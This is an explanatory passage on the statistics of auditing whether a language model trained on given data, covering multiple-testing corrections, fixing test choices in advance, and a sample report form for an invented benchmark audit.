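The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests and an overall level of 5%, each test is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0005. The chance of even one false accusation is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold also lowers each test's power.

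The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of accusations that are false. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest and gives the p-value at rank $k$ a limit of $0.05\,k/m$. The auditor then finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that result and all those ranked before it. For ten tests, the six lowest p-values might be:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
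|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.200 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |

If the other four p-values are above 0.2, the fourth is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags four results, including the third, which is above its own limit. Bonferroni would flag two, and an auditor who made no correction would flag five.

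The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, note that p-values are dependent when they use the same comparison data, as when an auditor runs one benchmark on several models. A stricter version, which works under any dependence, divides every limit by $1+1/2+\dots+1/m$, or 2.93 for ten tests. It would flag only the first result here.

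Benjamini–Hochberg also suits an auditor who wants to name individual documents. Liu, Zeng and colleagues apply a version of it to the documents' p-values, which limits the share of false identifications in the list but can make the list very short. When they set that limit at 10%, their method found fewer than 6% of WikiMIA's members for the 20-billion-parameter model, even though WikiMIA's date gap made members easier to identify.

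Neither correction replaces the prior. Colquhoun (2015) points out in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* that corrections for multiple tests leave the p-value unchanged when there is only one test, so they don't address the risk that a single significant result is false. They also don't correct bias, so a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ from an unfair comparison remains significant after both corrections.

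### Choices to fix before the test

An auditor can also run many tests on one model and one dataset without counting them. Loss, the zlib ratio, and five values of K for both Min-K% and Min-K%++ make 12 scores. Using each score with and without clipping, and with each of three possible reference models, gives 72 versions of the test. Their results would be strongly correlated, but even if they were equivalent to only ten independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 on a dataset the model was not trained on would be 40%. An auditor who wanted to clear a developer could instead pick the version with the highest p-value.

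Published studies make these choices differently. For Min-K%, Shi and colleagues chose a K of 20, while Zarzecki and colleagues used 5. The choice of reference can matter even more. In the SPECTRA experiments, changing the reference raised the p-value for the same unused papers from 0.003 to 0.59.

The significance threshold is also a choice. Zarzecki and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.1 for post-hoc dataset inference, partly because the p-values for data the models had trained on were too high. They disclosed the change, which affected only one verdict. The largest OLMo 2 model's p-value of 0.06 on the GSM8K training split counted as a correct detection instead of a miss. In an audit where the auditor doesn't know whether the model trained on the data, the same change could lead to an accusation.

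Auditors also need to decide how to combine repeated runs. If they average three independent p-values and the null hypothesis is true, the average falls below 0.1 only 0.45% of the time, compared with 10% for a single p-value. A high average is therefore weak evidence of non-use, as is a high combined p-value in LLM Dataset Inference.

The safest approach is to develop the test on other documents and write down the score, K, clipping rule, reference, threshold and method of combining runs before scoring the suspect set. If the auditor later tries another version, the report should include it and count it as an additional test.

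### A report form

The form below follows the order in which a reader should check an audit. If the comparison is unfair or the units are not independent, a reader cannot rely on the effect and p-value reported later in the form.

The example audit is invented. Before publishing a reading benchmark, its owner wrote two equivalent sets of four questions for each of 150 passages. An auditor later tested four models, and the form shows the result for Model C.

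| Item | Entry for Model C |
|---|---|
| Comparison, and why it is fair | Mean log-probability of the published questions minus that of the private ones. The same process produced both sets, and the owner edited neither after choosing which to publish. |
| Source of randomness | A separate coin flip for each passage, which the owner recorded with a third party before publication. The p-value comes from 100,000 random sign patterns. |
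| Independent units | 150 passages, not 600 questions |
| Effect with interval | 0.012 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022), $d_z$ = 0.20, one-sided p = 0.008 |
| Power | 96% if the effect is 0.020, as in the auditor's own trained models, and 41% if it is half that |
| Results on known used and unused sets | Significant for all three small models that the auditor trained on the published questions. Of 20 models older than the benchmark, one had a p-value below 0.05. |
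| Number of tests run | Four models with one score and no clipping, all fixed beforehand. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125. |
| Exact claim | Model C's training data included some of the published questions, or text copied from them. |

Model C assigns the published wording about 1.2% higher probability per token than equivalent private wording (p = 0.008, one of four models tested). This is evidence that its training data included at least some of the published questions or copies of them, and the audit supports no stronger claim.

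The sentence uses the word "evidence" because the probability of use still depends on the prior. Compared with no effect, the observed t of 2.4 is about 5 times as probable if training produced the full effect of 0.020, and about 18 times as probable if it produced half of that. With a prior of 10%, the probability of use is therefore 37% if the auditor assumes the full effect and 67% if the auditor assumes half. With a prior of 50%, the corresponding probabilities are 84% and 95%. The audit does not identify which questions the model saw or where the developer got them, and it does not show that the model's benchmark score is too high.

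Model B's mean difference of 0.003 nats per token was not significant. The spread was the same as Model C's, which puts the upper 95% limit at 0.011. The strongest claim the auditor can make is "The audit found no significant evidence that Model B trained on the published questions, and its results are inconsistent with an average effect of 0.020 nats per token, but not with one of 0.010." The developer could still have trained on half of the questions, or on all of them early enough for much of the effect to fade. To write "Model B did not train on this benchmark", the auditor would need to have measured a low false-exclusion rate for models like Model B, and three small trained models are too few to establish one.
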